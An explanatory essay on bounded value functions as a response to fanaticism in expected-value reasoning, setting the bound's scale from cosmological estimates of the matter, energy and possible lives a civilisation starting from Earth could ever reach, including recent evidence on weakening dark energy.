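# Bounded value functions scaled to the resources a civilisation can reach

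## Why anyone would put an upper limit on value

A value function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected number. Value functions are used in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live, and in decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty. A value function is bounded if there is a limit that no outcome's number can exceed, however much good the outcome contains. Many familiar ethical theories have no such limit, and anyone who uses them to maximise expected value will give up almost any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Bounding the value function is an old way to avoid this. In one version, each extra unit of good counts almost in full until the total reaches roughly the most that a civilisation starting from Earth could physically create, and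 further units count for less and less.

### The total view and expected value

The simplest theory without a limit is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing. An introductory survey, *Population Ethics*, gives the value of a population as N × Q, the number of people multiplied by their average quality of life. A hundred people at wellbeing 10 and two hundred at wellbeing 5 both come to 1,000, so the two worlds are equally good. Each additional life adds as much value as an equally happy one before it, even after a trillion lives.

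The outcomes of choices are rarely certain, so a theory also needs a way to rank gambles. The usual way is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If every life saved adds the same value, then saving 10 people for sure is as good as an even chance of saving 9 or 11. A 1% chance of saving 2,000 people has an expected value of 20 lives, so it ranks above both.

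This arithmetic requires a definition of "twice as good", which can be given in terms of gambles. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future could be, compares a lesser future for certain with a coin toss that brings the best achievable future on heads and early human extinction on tails. If the two options are equally good, the best future is exactly twice as good as the lesser one, and if the toss is better, it is more than twice as good. Similarly, an outcome is a hundred times as good as another if a 1% chance of it, with nothing otherwise, is as good as the other for certain. For this method to give consistent numbers, the ranking of gambles has to meet conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, such as comparing every pair of gambles and being transitive. If the ranking meets those conditions, a value function exists,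 and only its zero and its unit are a matter of choice, as with a temperature scale.

Suppose that comparisons between gambles determine how much better one outcome is than another. On this view, value has a limit if, for some good outcome and some probability above zero, no prize is large enough to make that probability of getting it better than the good outcome for certain. Some philosophers think there are facts about amounts of value that don't depend on gambles. They can leave value unlimited and put the limit on a second quantity, utility, which rises with value but more and more slowly. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, distinguishes value from utility; Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, observes that one need not separate them to ask how much a tiny chance should count. From here on, "value function" means whichever number one takes the expectation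 of.

### The devil's deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years, with a probability 0.1% lower again, and the person accepts that too. After an hour and 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has a chance of working below one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

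| Swaps accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Probability that it works | Expected happy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 | about 5 × 10^692 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 | about 2 × 10^49,978 |

Someone who maximises expected happy years has no reason to stop swapping, since each swap multiplies the expectation by almost ten. It is hard to see where anyone else should stop either. At every step, it seems absurdly cautious to turn down ten times as much life to avoid a 0.1% fall in the odds, yet the last ticket seems worth much less than the first.

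Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble is general. Every theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of these features:

- **Fanaticism** (their own word is recklessness). For any sure good, however great, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite payoff so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- **Timidity.** Some slight fall in the probability of a payoff cannot be made up for by any increase in its size. However strictly one reads "slight", there is a payoff, and a pair of probabilities that close together, such that the payoff at the higher probability is no worse than any finite payoff whatever at the lower one.
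- **Non-transitivity.** There are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the same steps as the devil example. If a theory is not timid, then starting from any sure good, one can repeatedly lower the probability slightly and find a payoff big enough to make each new gamble better than the last. A finite number of these reductions brings the probability from certainty down to any level one likes. They cannot stall at a threshold, because one slight reduction can reach it and the next can cross it. If betterness is transitive, the final long shot is better than the original sure good, which is fanaticism.

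A few philosophers, most thoroughly Larry Temkin, have explored giving up transitivity. Anyone who uses a value function to rank gambles by a single number cannot do this, because "higher than" is transitive among numbers. They must accept either fanaticism or timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas find both hard to believe.

### Why having no limit leads to fanaticism

Maximising expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. Let v(x) be the value of some sure good x, let getting nothing have value 0, and let p be any probability above zero. Some outcome then has a value greater than v(x)/p, so a gamble that gives that outcome with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has a higher expected value than x, however small p is.

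1. Because v has no limit, some finite payoff y has a value greater than v(x)/p.
2. A chance p of y, and nothing otherwise, has expected value p × v(y).
3. By step 1 that is more than v(x), so the gamble is better than the sure good.

Step 1 fails when value has an upper limit. If no outcome's value can exceed L, then a chance p of any outcome is worth at most p × L, which is less than v(x) when p is small enough. So, assuming options are ranked by expected value, fanaticism is equivalent to value having no limit, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, and timidity is equivalent to value being bounded.

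The total view has no limit, and its gambles can be put in figures. At odds of one in 10^100, a gamble beats saving a billion lives for certain as soon as the prize is more than 10^109 equally good lives. Wilkinson's own example is a donor with $2,000. One charity would use the money to prevent a death from malaria, for certain. The other does speculative research that just might, in the very distant future, allow an enormous number of blissful lives. With enough lives at stake the research has the higher expected value, however small its chance of success. (Wilkinson ends up defending fanaticism, on the ground that the alternatives are worse.)

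Losing the gamble can also do harm. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss with a gamble that has a 99.99999% chance of producing a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering. On the total view, the gamble is better if the outcome in the remaining 0.00001% is good enough.

Switching to another standard theory of population ethics does not help much. Wilkinson notes that ranking outcomes by average wellbeing also leads to fanaticism, since a single blissful life, if long enough, can raise the average as high as one likes. Theories that give priority to the worse off also set no upper limit on value.

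Real decisions can involve tiny chances of enormous value. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. If that figure has even a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is still 10^50. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one part in 10^30 would then be worth 10^20 lives, over ten billion times the number of people now alive. Someone who counts lives without limit and accepts those inputs should give up almost any present good for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

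### Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg gamble

Two older puzzles support the same point. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun but asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to bring back much more the next day. Pascal gives him a one-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the bigger the promise, the less likely the man is to keep it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will deliver on any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

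Pascal has fixed the probability that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger exploits this. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger now offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 days in exchange for one. He puts no upper limit on the value of happy days and can find no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet. A more sceptical Pascal would have lost it too, since the mugger could have offered a larger but still finite number of days.

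The St Petersburg gamble goes back to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a version in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then wins $2^n, where n is the number of flips. There is a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected winnings are infinite. Judged by expected value, the game is worth any price, even though it pays $4 or less three times in four.

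Gabriel Cramér proposed a cap in 1728, arguing that money beyond ten or twenty million coins is of no use to a sensible person. If every prize above 2^24 dollars (about 17 million) counts as no better than 2^24, the game is worth $25. The first 24 possible outcomes still add a dollar each to the game's expected value, and all the rest together add one more.

Cramér also suggested a milder remedy, letting the value of money grow as its square root. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, used the logarithm in 1738. Both make the original game worth a finite sum, but neither function has an upper limit, so a game with larger prizes can still have infinite expected value. With square roots, prizes of 4^n dollars are enough, because the square root of 4^n is 2^n. A function that grows more slowly only requires bigger prizes. An upper limit keeps the expected value finite however large the prizes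 are, and the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded functions in 1970 for this reason.

Without an upper limit on value, the gamble also can't be given a sensible value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that no finite value is high enough, because a version of the game cut off after enough flips is always worth more. If the gamble is valued at 1,000 units, for example, a version that ends after 1,001 flips is worth 1,001. But if a ticket for the full game is worth more than every finite amount, it is worth more than any prize it can actually deliver. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two separate St Petersburg tickets. Whatever the second ticket won, its holder would gladly trade the winnings for the first ticket, still unplayed. Yet before either is played, neither ticket is better, because they are the same gamble.

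### Limiting value instead of ignoring small chances

One could try to stop the mugger by ignoring very improbable outcomes, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714, but an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. That probability is well above any threshold for ignoring an outcome, but if one divides the outcome into enough slightly different ways the ten years might go, each falls below the threshold and the offer counts for nothing.

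Aversion to risk is another possible way to avoid fanaticism. In the best-developed theory, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a risk-averse person gives long shots less weight than their probability. That weight is still above zero, so a large enough prize makes up for it unless the value of prizes has a limit. A bounded value function avoids fanaticism while leaving probabilities as they are and, as Forethought notes, does so smoothly and within the standard rules of expected utility.

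### Where to put the limit

These arguments leave open how high the limit should be. Cramér based his on what a person could reasonably want, but one could also base it on intuitions about a good future. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, free and wonderfully happy. Someone who thinks this has most of the value of the best possible outcome would set a low limit. If the limit were far above the value of any outcome that anyone could bring about, the function would be almost a straight line over all those outcomes.

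The proposal is to base the limit's scale on what is physically possible. Let E be the attainable resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use, or the amount of good these could support. Let K, the bend scale, be the amount of good at which the value function stops being roughly linear and begins to flatten. A calibrated function is a bounded value function whose K is set from an estimate of E.

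Well below K, a second billion happy lives adds nearly as much value as the first, much as it does on the total view. Beyond K, each further billion adds less than the one before, and the total value never exceeds the limit. If the devil offered a whole civilisation more happy lives, his early swaps would be as tempting as before, because ten times the lives would be worth nearly ten times as much. The trading would stop somewhere past K, where another factor of ten would add too little value to make up for a 0.1% fall in probability.

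## How much matter, energy and life is within reach

A calibrated function needs an estimate of E, the resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. Cosmology gives a fairly precise estimate of the matter available. How much good that matter could support depends on further assumptions about energy, computers and the kinds of beings that will exist, and these change the answer far more than the cosmology does.

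### Why the reachable region is finite

Most galaxies are already out of reach, even for a light signal sent today, because space is expanding and the expansion is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how far anything can get under the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration.

1. Gravity holds our own Local Group of 55 galaxies together, but the distances between such groups keep growing. In the long run they double about every 12 billion years.
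2. Light travels at the same speed throughout. As the groups spread apart, it passes fewer of them in the same time.
3. Each time the distances double, light's progress from group to group halves.
4. A series in which each term is half the one before has a finite sum. Light leaving now will therefore pass only a finite number of galaxies, however long it travels.

To calculate that sum, cosmologists measure distances on today's scale. Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to its size now. Light that leaves now can cover a distance equal to the integral of c/a(t) over all future time, where c is the speed of light. If space were already doubling in size at its long-run rate, light would cover 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that, and 17.3 billion in all. Space is currently expanding somewhat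 faster, which reduces the total to 16.5 billion light years.

Ord calls the sphere of that radius around Earth the affectable universe, and distinguishes it from three larger regions, all centred on us.

| Region | Radius (billion light years) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | Everything that something leaving Earth now could ever reach |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | Everything whose light or other signals could have reached Earth by now |
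| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Everything an observer who stayed here for ever could see |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Everything that travellers from Earth could ever see |

The farthest that light can travel, from the Big Bang to the infinite future, is 62.9 billion light years on today's scale. Light from the Big Bang has already travelled 46.4 billion of these, which leaves 16.5 billion, the radius of the affectable universe. A traveller who went to the edge of that region and looked outward could eventually see another 62.9 billion light years, for a total of 79.4 billion light years from here.

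Only the affectable universe matters for E. The observable universe, which people often mistake for the limit of what a civilisation could achieve, contains more than twenty times as many galaxies as we could ever reach.

### Galaxies, stars and starlight

The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. Ord calculates 17.5 billion from an estimate of how densely galaxies fill space, then rounds up to reflect the uncertainty.

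The number of reachable galaxies is falling, but so slowly that E is practically constant on any timescale that concerns people now. The region's radius shrinks by about a light year every year, which puts three more galaxies out of reach and removes one part in five billion of the volume. A civilisation that waited 100 million years before setting out would lose about 2% of the galaxies, and one that waited a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group would be reachable.

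The number of stars is less certain. Ord gives a range of 10^21 to 10^23, which is wide mostly because the average number of stars per galaxy is uncertain. With 20 billion galaxies, an average of 50 billion stars per galaxy gives a total of 10^21, and an average of 500 billion gives 10^22. The Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion stars, and Ord's estimates of total starlight imply that the average galaxy is only about a twentieth as bright as the Milky Way.

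Ord's figures for mass also favour the low end. The affectable universe has a mass of around 10^53 kg, counting energy as mass. Dark energy makes up 69% of this. Of the matter, 98% is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that it may be impossible to collect. The remaining 2% is about 6 × 10^50 kg. An average star has half the mass of the Sun, or 10^30 kg, so this is enough for at most 6 × 10^20 stars. Ord rounds the total mass roughly, so the result is consistent with 10^21 stars but hard to reconcile with 10^22.

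Some writers give much lower numbers because they assume slower travel. At a constant speed, the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that speed, so a civilisation limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as one travelling at light speed. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that sending probes to every reachable galaxy would be relatively simple for a civilisation that already spans the stars. A LessWrong post, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, gives the paper's counts as 4.13 billion galaxies at 99% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. The cube rule alone would leave about 530 million at 50%. The lower count is consistent with probes that coast, since the expansion of space gradually slows anything with mass.

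Even the highest of these counts is only about a fifth of Ord's, probably because the two papers count small galaxies differently. Multiplying 4.13 billion galaxies by 100 billion stars per galaxy gives about 4 × 10^20, the number of reachable stars in Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*. Bostrom's later work uses a range from 10^18 stars for travel at half the speed of light to 10^20 for travel at 99% of it.

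The energy available from the stars depends on how a civilisation extracts it. The 10^53 kg corresponds to about 10^70 joules. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, and all the starlight in the affectable universe totals less than 10^65 joules. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could feed the usable 2% of matter into black holes would get around 3 × 10^66 joules, at least thirty times as much as from starlight.

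### From stars to lives

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way. He assumed 10^13 stars with ten billion people living around each, or 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for a century, more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

Bostrom then replaced the people with digital minds, meaning computer simulations detailed enough to have human experiences. Computers powered by one star would perform 10^42 operations per second, and one mind would need 10^17. The same supercluster could then run 10^38 minds at a time, which is 10^15 times the biological population. Each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

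Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends both calculations to every reachable star and for as long as the resources last. The table lists the assumptions in round numbers.

| | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Stars reached | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| What the stars support | One star in ten has a habitable planet, with a billion people on it | Solar collectors around each star capture 4 × 10^26 watts, enough for 10^47 operations per second |
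| Duration | A billion years | 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years |
| Needed for one life | 100 years | 10^18 operations per second for 100 years, or about 10^27 operations |
| Total | 10^35 lives | 10^85 operations, or 10^58 lives |

In the biological case, 10^19 planets with 10^9 people on each would hold 10^28 people at a time. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10^35 lives over a billion years. Bostrom regards this as a great underestimate, because settlers could also build planets from spare matter or live in rotating cylinders in space, and either would add orders of magnitude.

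The digital case relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A star like the Sun gives off 4 × 10^26 joules every second, so computers that came close to the minimum could perform about 10^47 operations per second. *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of the chapter, gives the same totals of 10^85 operations and 10^58 lives.

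Treating every star as a Sun makes little difference to the total power, even though most stars are smaller. Together, 10^20 Suns would emit 4 × 10^46 watts, the same as Ord's estimate for all the starlight in the affectable universe. The affectable universe has more stars than Bostrom assumes, but they are dimmer on average.

Other inputs matter more. In the 2014 estimate, each star yields 100,000 times as much computing as in the 2003 one. Arbital's figure for a human mind is only 10^16 operations per second (100 billion neurons, a thousand synapses per neuron, and a hundred operations per synapse per second). Using it would raise the number of lives a hundredfold. The 10^52 digital lives in Tarsney's example come from an earlier, more cautious version of Bostrom's calculation. Every version assumes that no other civilisation has claimed the stars first.

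Estimating the amount of good from the number of lives requires another assumption, that a digital life contains about as much good as a happy human one. A commenter on Bostrom's passage doubts that this makes sense. Digital minds might be practically immortal, easy to copy and capable of a much wider range of feeling than ours, or they might form swarms without clear individuals. The number of human-sized lives could then be a poor measure of how much good there was.

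### Physical limits on computation

Bostrom intends his estimate of 10^85 operations as a lower bound. Two calculations of an upper bound both give about 10^120, though they measure different things.

Lloyd (2001), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how much computing the universe could have done so far. Quantum mechanics limits any system to about 6 × 10^33 changes from one distinguishable state to another per second for each joule of energy. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe and found that the matter could have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. The result covers the past and a region much larger than the one we can affect, so it is not an estimate of E, although people sometimes quote it as one.

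Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagined a future civilisation that sends out machines in all directions at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn whatever matter they meet into radiation and beam it back to a central computer. Only energy from matter within half the distance to the horizon, an eighth of the volume, can reach the computer, because radiation from farther out would never arrive. The expansion of space also weakens the radiation, on average to an eighth of its original energy. The computer therefore receives 1/64 of the energy in all the matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

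The amount of computing this energy allows depends on the temperature. The universe is cooling, but in an accelerating universe the horizon gives off faint radiation, which stops the temperature from falling below about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin. By Landauer's principle, processing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.6 × 10^−53 joules. Dividing the energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most that anyone could process at one place in all the future.

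This is 10^35 times Bostrom's figure. Krauss and Starkman's computer has about a thousand times as much energy, because it consumes matter instead of collecting starlight. The other factor of 10^32 comes from running at 3 × 10^−30 kelvin instead of room temperature. A civilisation would have to wait over a trillion years for the universe to get that cold, and then compute extremely slowly to avoid warming its machines. Ord warns that reliable hardware may be impossible near such temperatures, and treats the gain from waiting only as an upper bound.

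The figure of 1.35 × 10^120 is in one respect too low an upper limit for E, because Krauss and Starkman require the results to end up in one place, while happy lives count wherever they are. Ord points out that a civilisation that only wanted the largest total would compute separately in each group of galaxies. If it could use all the matter in the affectable universe this way, at the lowest possible temperature, it could process about 10^122 bits.

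### Whether finite resources make value finite

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue from limits of this kind that only a finite amount of value can be at stake in a decision. They begin with economic growth, which at 2% a year would make the world economy 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so exponential growth must end.

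Their general argument applies to value of any sort:

1. The matter within reach is finite, because of the accelerating expansion. (They put the horizon at 14.5 billion light years, which would make the region about a third smaller than Ord's.)
2. The time for using it is finite as well. On current theories ordinary matter eventually decays and black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles.
3. A region of finite size and energy can store only a finite amount of information. A limit due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, proportional to the region's radius times its energy, allows 8.3 × 10^121 bits in the reachable universe.
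4. Finitely many bits can distinguish only finitely many states of the world. In any ranking of those states, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can represent even the preference of someone who thinks certain goods are infinitely better than others, such as a person who wouldn't trade one banana for any number of blueberries. The Milky Way has enough mass for at most 3 × 10^45 blueberries, so anyone who values a banana slightly more than that many blueberries will always choose the banana.

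If known physics is right, the argument seems sound, but it limits what we can attain without changing the value function. The total view is still unbounded, and Pascal's mugger was offering something that known physics rules out. Sandberg and Manheim concede that if there is any chance they are wrong, infinite expected value comes back. A calibrated value function uses physics only to set its scale.

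### How much E depends on the unit

The estimates so far, grouped by what they count, are these.

| Unit | Estimate of E | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 2 × 10^10 | Ord, travelling at light speed |
| Stars | 10^18 to 10^20 | Bostrom, at 50% to 99% of light speed |
| Stars | 10^21 to 10^23 | Ord, travelling at light speed |
| Joules | Under 10^65 | Ord, starlight only |
| Joules | 3.5 × 10^67 | Krauss and Starkman, energy collected in one place |
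| Joules | 10^70 | Ord, everything including dark energy |
| Operations | 10^85 | Bostrom, starlight at room temperature |
| Bits processed | 1.35 × 10^120 | Krauss and Starkman, near the lowest possible temperature |
| Bits stored | 8.3 × 10^121 | Sandberg and Manheim, Bekenstein's limit |
| Biological lives | 10^35 | Bostrom, natural or terraformed planets |
| Digital lives | 10^58 | Bostrom, 10^27 operations per life |
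| Digital lives | 10^93 | Krauss and Starkman's limit divided by 10^27 bits per life |

The numbers run from 10^10 to nearly 10^122, but much of that spread comes from using different units. Twenty billion galaxies and 10^70 joules, for example, describe the same region. A bend scale could use either unit, provided that one also said how much good a galaxy or a joule can support.

Most of the uncertainty is in that conversion. Measured in lives, E is 10^35 if only biological people on planets count, 10^58 if digital minds count too, and 10^93 if those minds can run near the lowest temperature the universe allows. The first two estimates assume much the same stars but differ by a factor of 10^23, while estimates of the number of stars differ by a factor of only about 10^5.

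The results of a calibrated function depend heavily on which total sets K. With K at 10^35 lives, a digital civilisation of 10^58 lives would be far beyond the point where the function flattens, and nearly all of its members would add almost nothing to the value of the world. With K at 10^58, the function would be almost linear well past 10^35 lives, so it would rank any gamble over biological futures of that size almost exactly as the total view does. We can't choose between the two totals on physical grounds, because the choice depends on whether simulated minds have wellbeing, and how much.

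## How far the estimates could be wrong

The estimates of E assume a particular cosmology, travel at close to the speed of light, no competitors, and a fixed amount of energy per life. A miscount of the galaxies or a late start would probably change E by less than a factor of ten. Slow travel or nearby rivals could cut it by a factor of a million or more. More efficient minds could raise it by a factor of over 10^30. If dark energy fades, E may have no limit.

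### What dark energy does to the reachable region

Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light years assumes that dark energy keeps the same density as space expands. Cosmologists describe the alternatives with a number w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. When distances in space grow by a factor a, the density of dark energy changes by a factor a^(−3(1+w)). The density stays constant if w is −1, falls if w is higher and rises if w is lower. If it falls, space expands more slowly than it would at constant density, so light can reach more galaxies.

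The table repeats Ord's distance calculation for other constant values of w, with the same density of matter and the same expansion rate today.

| w | Radius light can reach (billion light years) | Galaxies, relative to w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 0.65 |
| −1 | 16.5 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1.6 |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 67 | 70 |
| −0.4 | 170 | 1,100 |
| −1/3 or higher | No limit | No limit |

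When Ord was writing, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. If w is constant, an error of that size changes the number of galaxies by less than a factor of two.

If w stayed below −1, the future would also be shorter. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that the event horizon would shrink towards zero. The expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and perhaps atoms, which is known as the Big Rip. With w at −1.1, this would happen in about 115 billion years. A civilisation could still reach most of the galaxies by then, but it could not spend trillions of years computing in a cold universe.

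### Evidence that dark energy is weakening

The main evidence that w changes over time comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies. DESI measures how large that spacing appears at different distances, which shows how fast space was expanding at different times.

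*DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, the measurements favoured dark energy that changes over time over dark energy that stays constant, at 3.1σ. Adding type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness, gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ depending on the catalogue. If dark energy is constant, chance would produce a deviation of at least 3σ about once in 370 trials, and one of at least 4.2σ about once in 37,000. Physicists usually want 5σ before claiming a discovery.

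A recalibration of that catalogue has since reduced the 4.2σ figure to about 3.2σ, even though the supernova results on their own moved by less than 0.2σ (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Supernovae Unite*). Critics had also noticed that the brightness difference between near and distant supernovae was not the same in two of the catalogues. Defenders replied that better modelling and corrections for the supernovae each survey misses explained most of the mismatch. Camilleri and colleagues merged the two catalogues, 2,884 supernovae in all, and found a preference of 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on the statistic. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for its extra adjustable numbers, gave only a weak preference.

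Two other analyses from 2026 gave similar results. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added new measurements of distant hydrogen gas and found 2.7σ with the microwave background and 3.2σ with supernovae as well. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined six years of data from the separate Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the microwave background and found 3.0σ. Leaving any one kind of data out of that combination gave between 2.3σ and 3.2σ. All three teams used DESI's galaxy distances, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Dark Energy Survey's data alone give 2.2σ.

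Astronomers disagree about what these numbers mean. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) concludes that the recalibrated supernovae "do not strongly exclude a cosmological constant". Much depends on calibration. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, works out how errors in supernova distances produce a spurious change in w. Abbott and colleagues still find 2.6σ without supernovae, so calibration is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The Euclid space telescope should provide another check, using the shapes and clustering of galaxies. Its first major data release, which the Euclid Collaboration (2026) describes in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*,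 catalogues around a billion objects.

### What a weakening would do to E

These analyses fit the data with a straight line, w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of space relative to today. Camilleri and colleagues find w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60, so w is now about −0.86 and rising. If w stopped rising today, the reachable region would hold about twice as many galaxies as Ord's. If w kept following the line, it would pass −1/3 before space had doubled in size, and dark energy would soon be thinning out faster than matter. Light could then pass any number of galaxies, given enough time. So the same measurement is compatible with E doubling and with E having no limit.

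Wang (2025), in *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI*, extends the linear formula into the far future and predicts a "Big Stall" in which matter dominates again. Wang gives this prediction a confidence of more than 5σ, but that confidence depends on the formula holding for ever. Cosmologists chose the formula because it describes the past simply. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) points out that such formulas do not identify a physical endpoint. It explores an alternative in which dark energy and matter settle into a fixed ratio and dilute together, which would also end the acceleration and remove the limit on reachable distance.

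*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists three possible fates for the universe in light of the DESI results: a Big Rip, a return to domination by matter, and a collapse. The Big Rip has the least support. The fitted line puts w below −1 in the past, but *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) shows that such a temporary phase does not by itself lead to a rip. Gialamas (2026) fits the data well without any such phase in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*.

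Gialamas also gives a 93.8% probability that the energy of the dark-energy field has a negative minimum, in which case the universe would eventually collapse. That probability holds only for one simple model with particular starting assumptions, and Schilling calls a collapse a remote possibility. This scenario could raise or lower E, because slower expansion would bring more galaxies within reach but the collapse would limit the time for using them.

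Usable resources might stay finite even with no limit on distance. If matter dominated the universe's expansion from now on, the number of galaxies within reach would eventually grow in proportion to time. Stars may go on forming for up to 100 trillion years, and by then light could have reached roughly 100,000 times as many galaxies as Ord's region holds. Ord notes that much later, once most matter has decayed, collecting the scattered remains may take more energy than they yield.

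### Speed and delay

Uncertainty about travel speed can only lower E. Slowing intergalactic probes from 99% of light speed to 50%, the range Armstrong and Sandberg considered, reduces the number of reachable galaxies by a factor of 36. At a steady 2% of light speed, the number falls by a factor of 125,000. Below about 0.2% (Voyager 1 travels at about 0.006%), a ship starting from Earth's position may be unable to leave the Milky Way, and the starlight available falls by a factor of a billion.

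Ships could keep up a steady speed as space expands by stopping at galaxies along the way and accelerating again. A ship that coasts the whole way might get only half as far, which would cut the reachable volume to an eighth, but it would need less fuel to stop at the end. Armstrong and Sandberg's case for fast probes relies on known physics, but nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials, or one that can survive millions of years between galaxies.

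Delay matters much less. Even a wait of ten billion years would put only about 80% of the galaxies out of reach, a reduction of less than one order of magnitude. Ord calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion.

### Other civilisations

If another civilisation sets out when ours does and expands at the same speed, the two frontiers meet halfway. Such rivals at a distance D on every side would leave us a sphere of radius D/2. Rivals more than 33 billion light years away make no difference, because neither side can reach the midpoint. If they are 3.3 billion light years away, E falls to a thousandth of its value at light speed. At 330 million light years it falls to a millionth, or about 20,000 galaxies. A rival with a head start would get more than half of the space between us.

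In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues published a model of how common such rivals are. Their "grabby aliens" expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model also assumes that life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it can expand, so the chance that a given planet has produced an expanding civilisation rises steeply with the planet's age. Since many stars will burn for trillions of years, humanity seems on this assumption to have appeared surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. They treat the date of our own appearance as typical and use it to estimate how often expanding civilisations arise. Because we see none, they infer that these civilisations expand at high speed.

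The argument is weaker if small, long-lived stars rarely have planets suitable for advanced life, because humanity would then not be early and we would not need rival civilisations to explain its timing.

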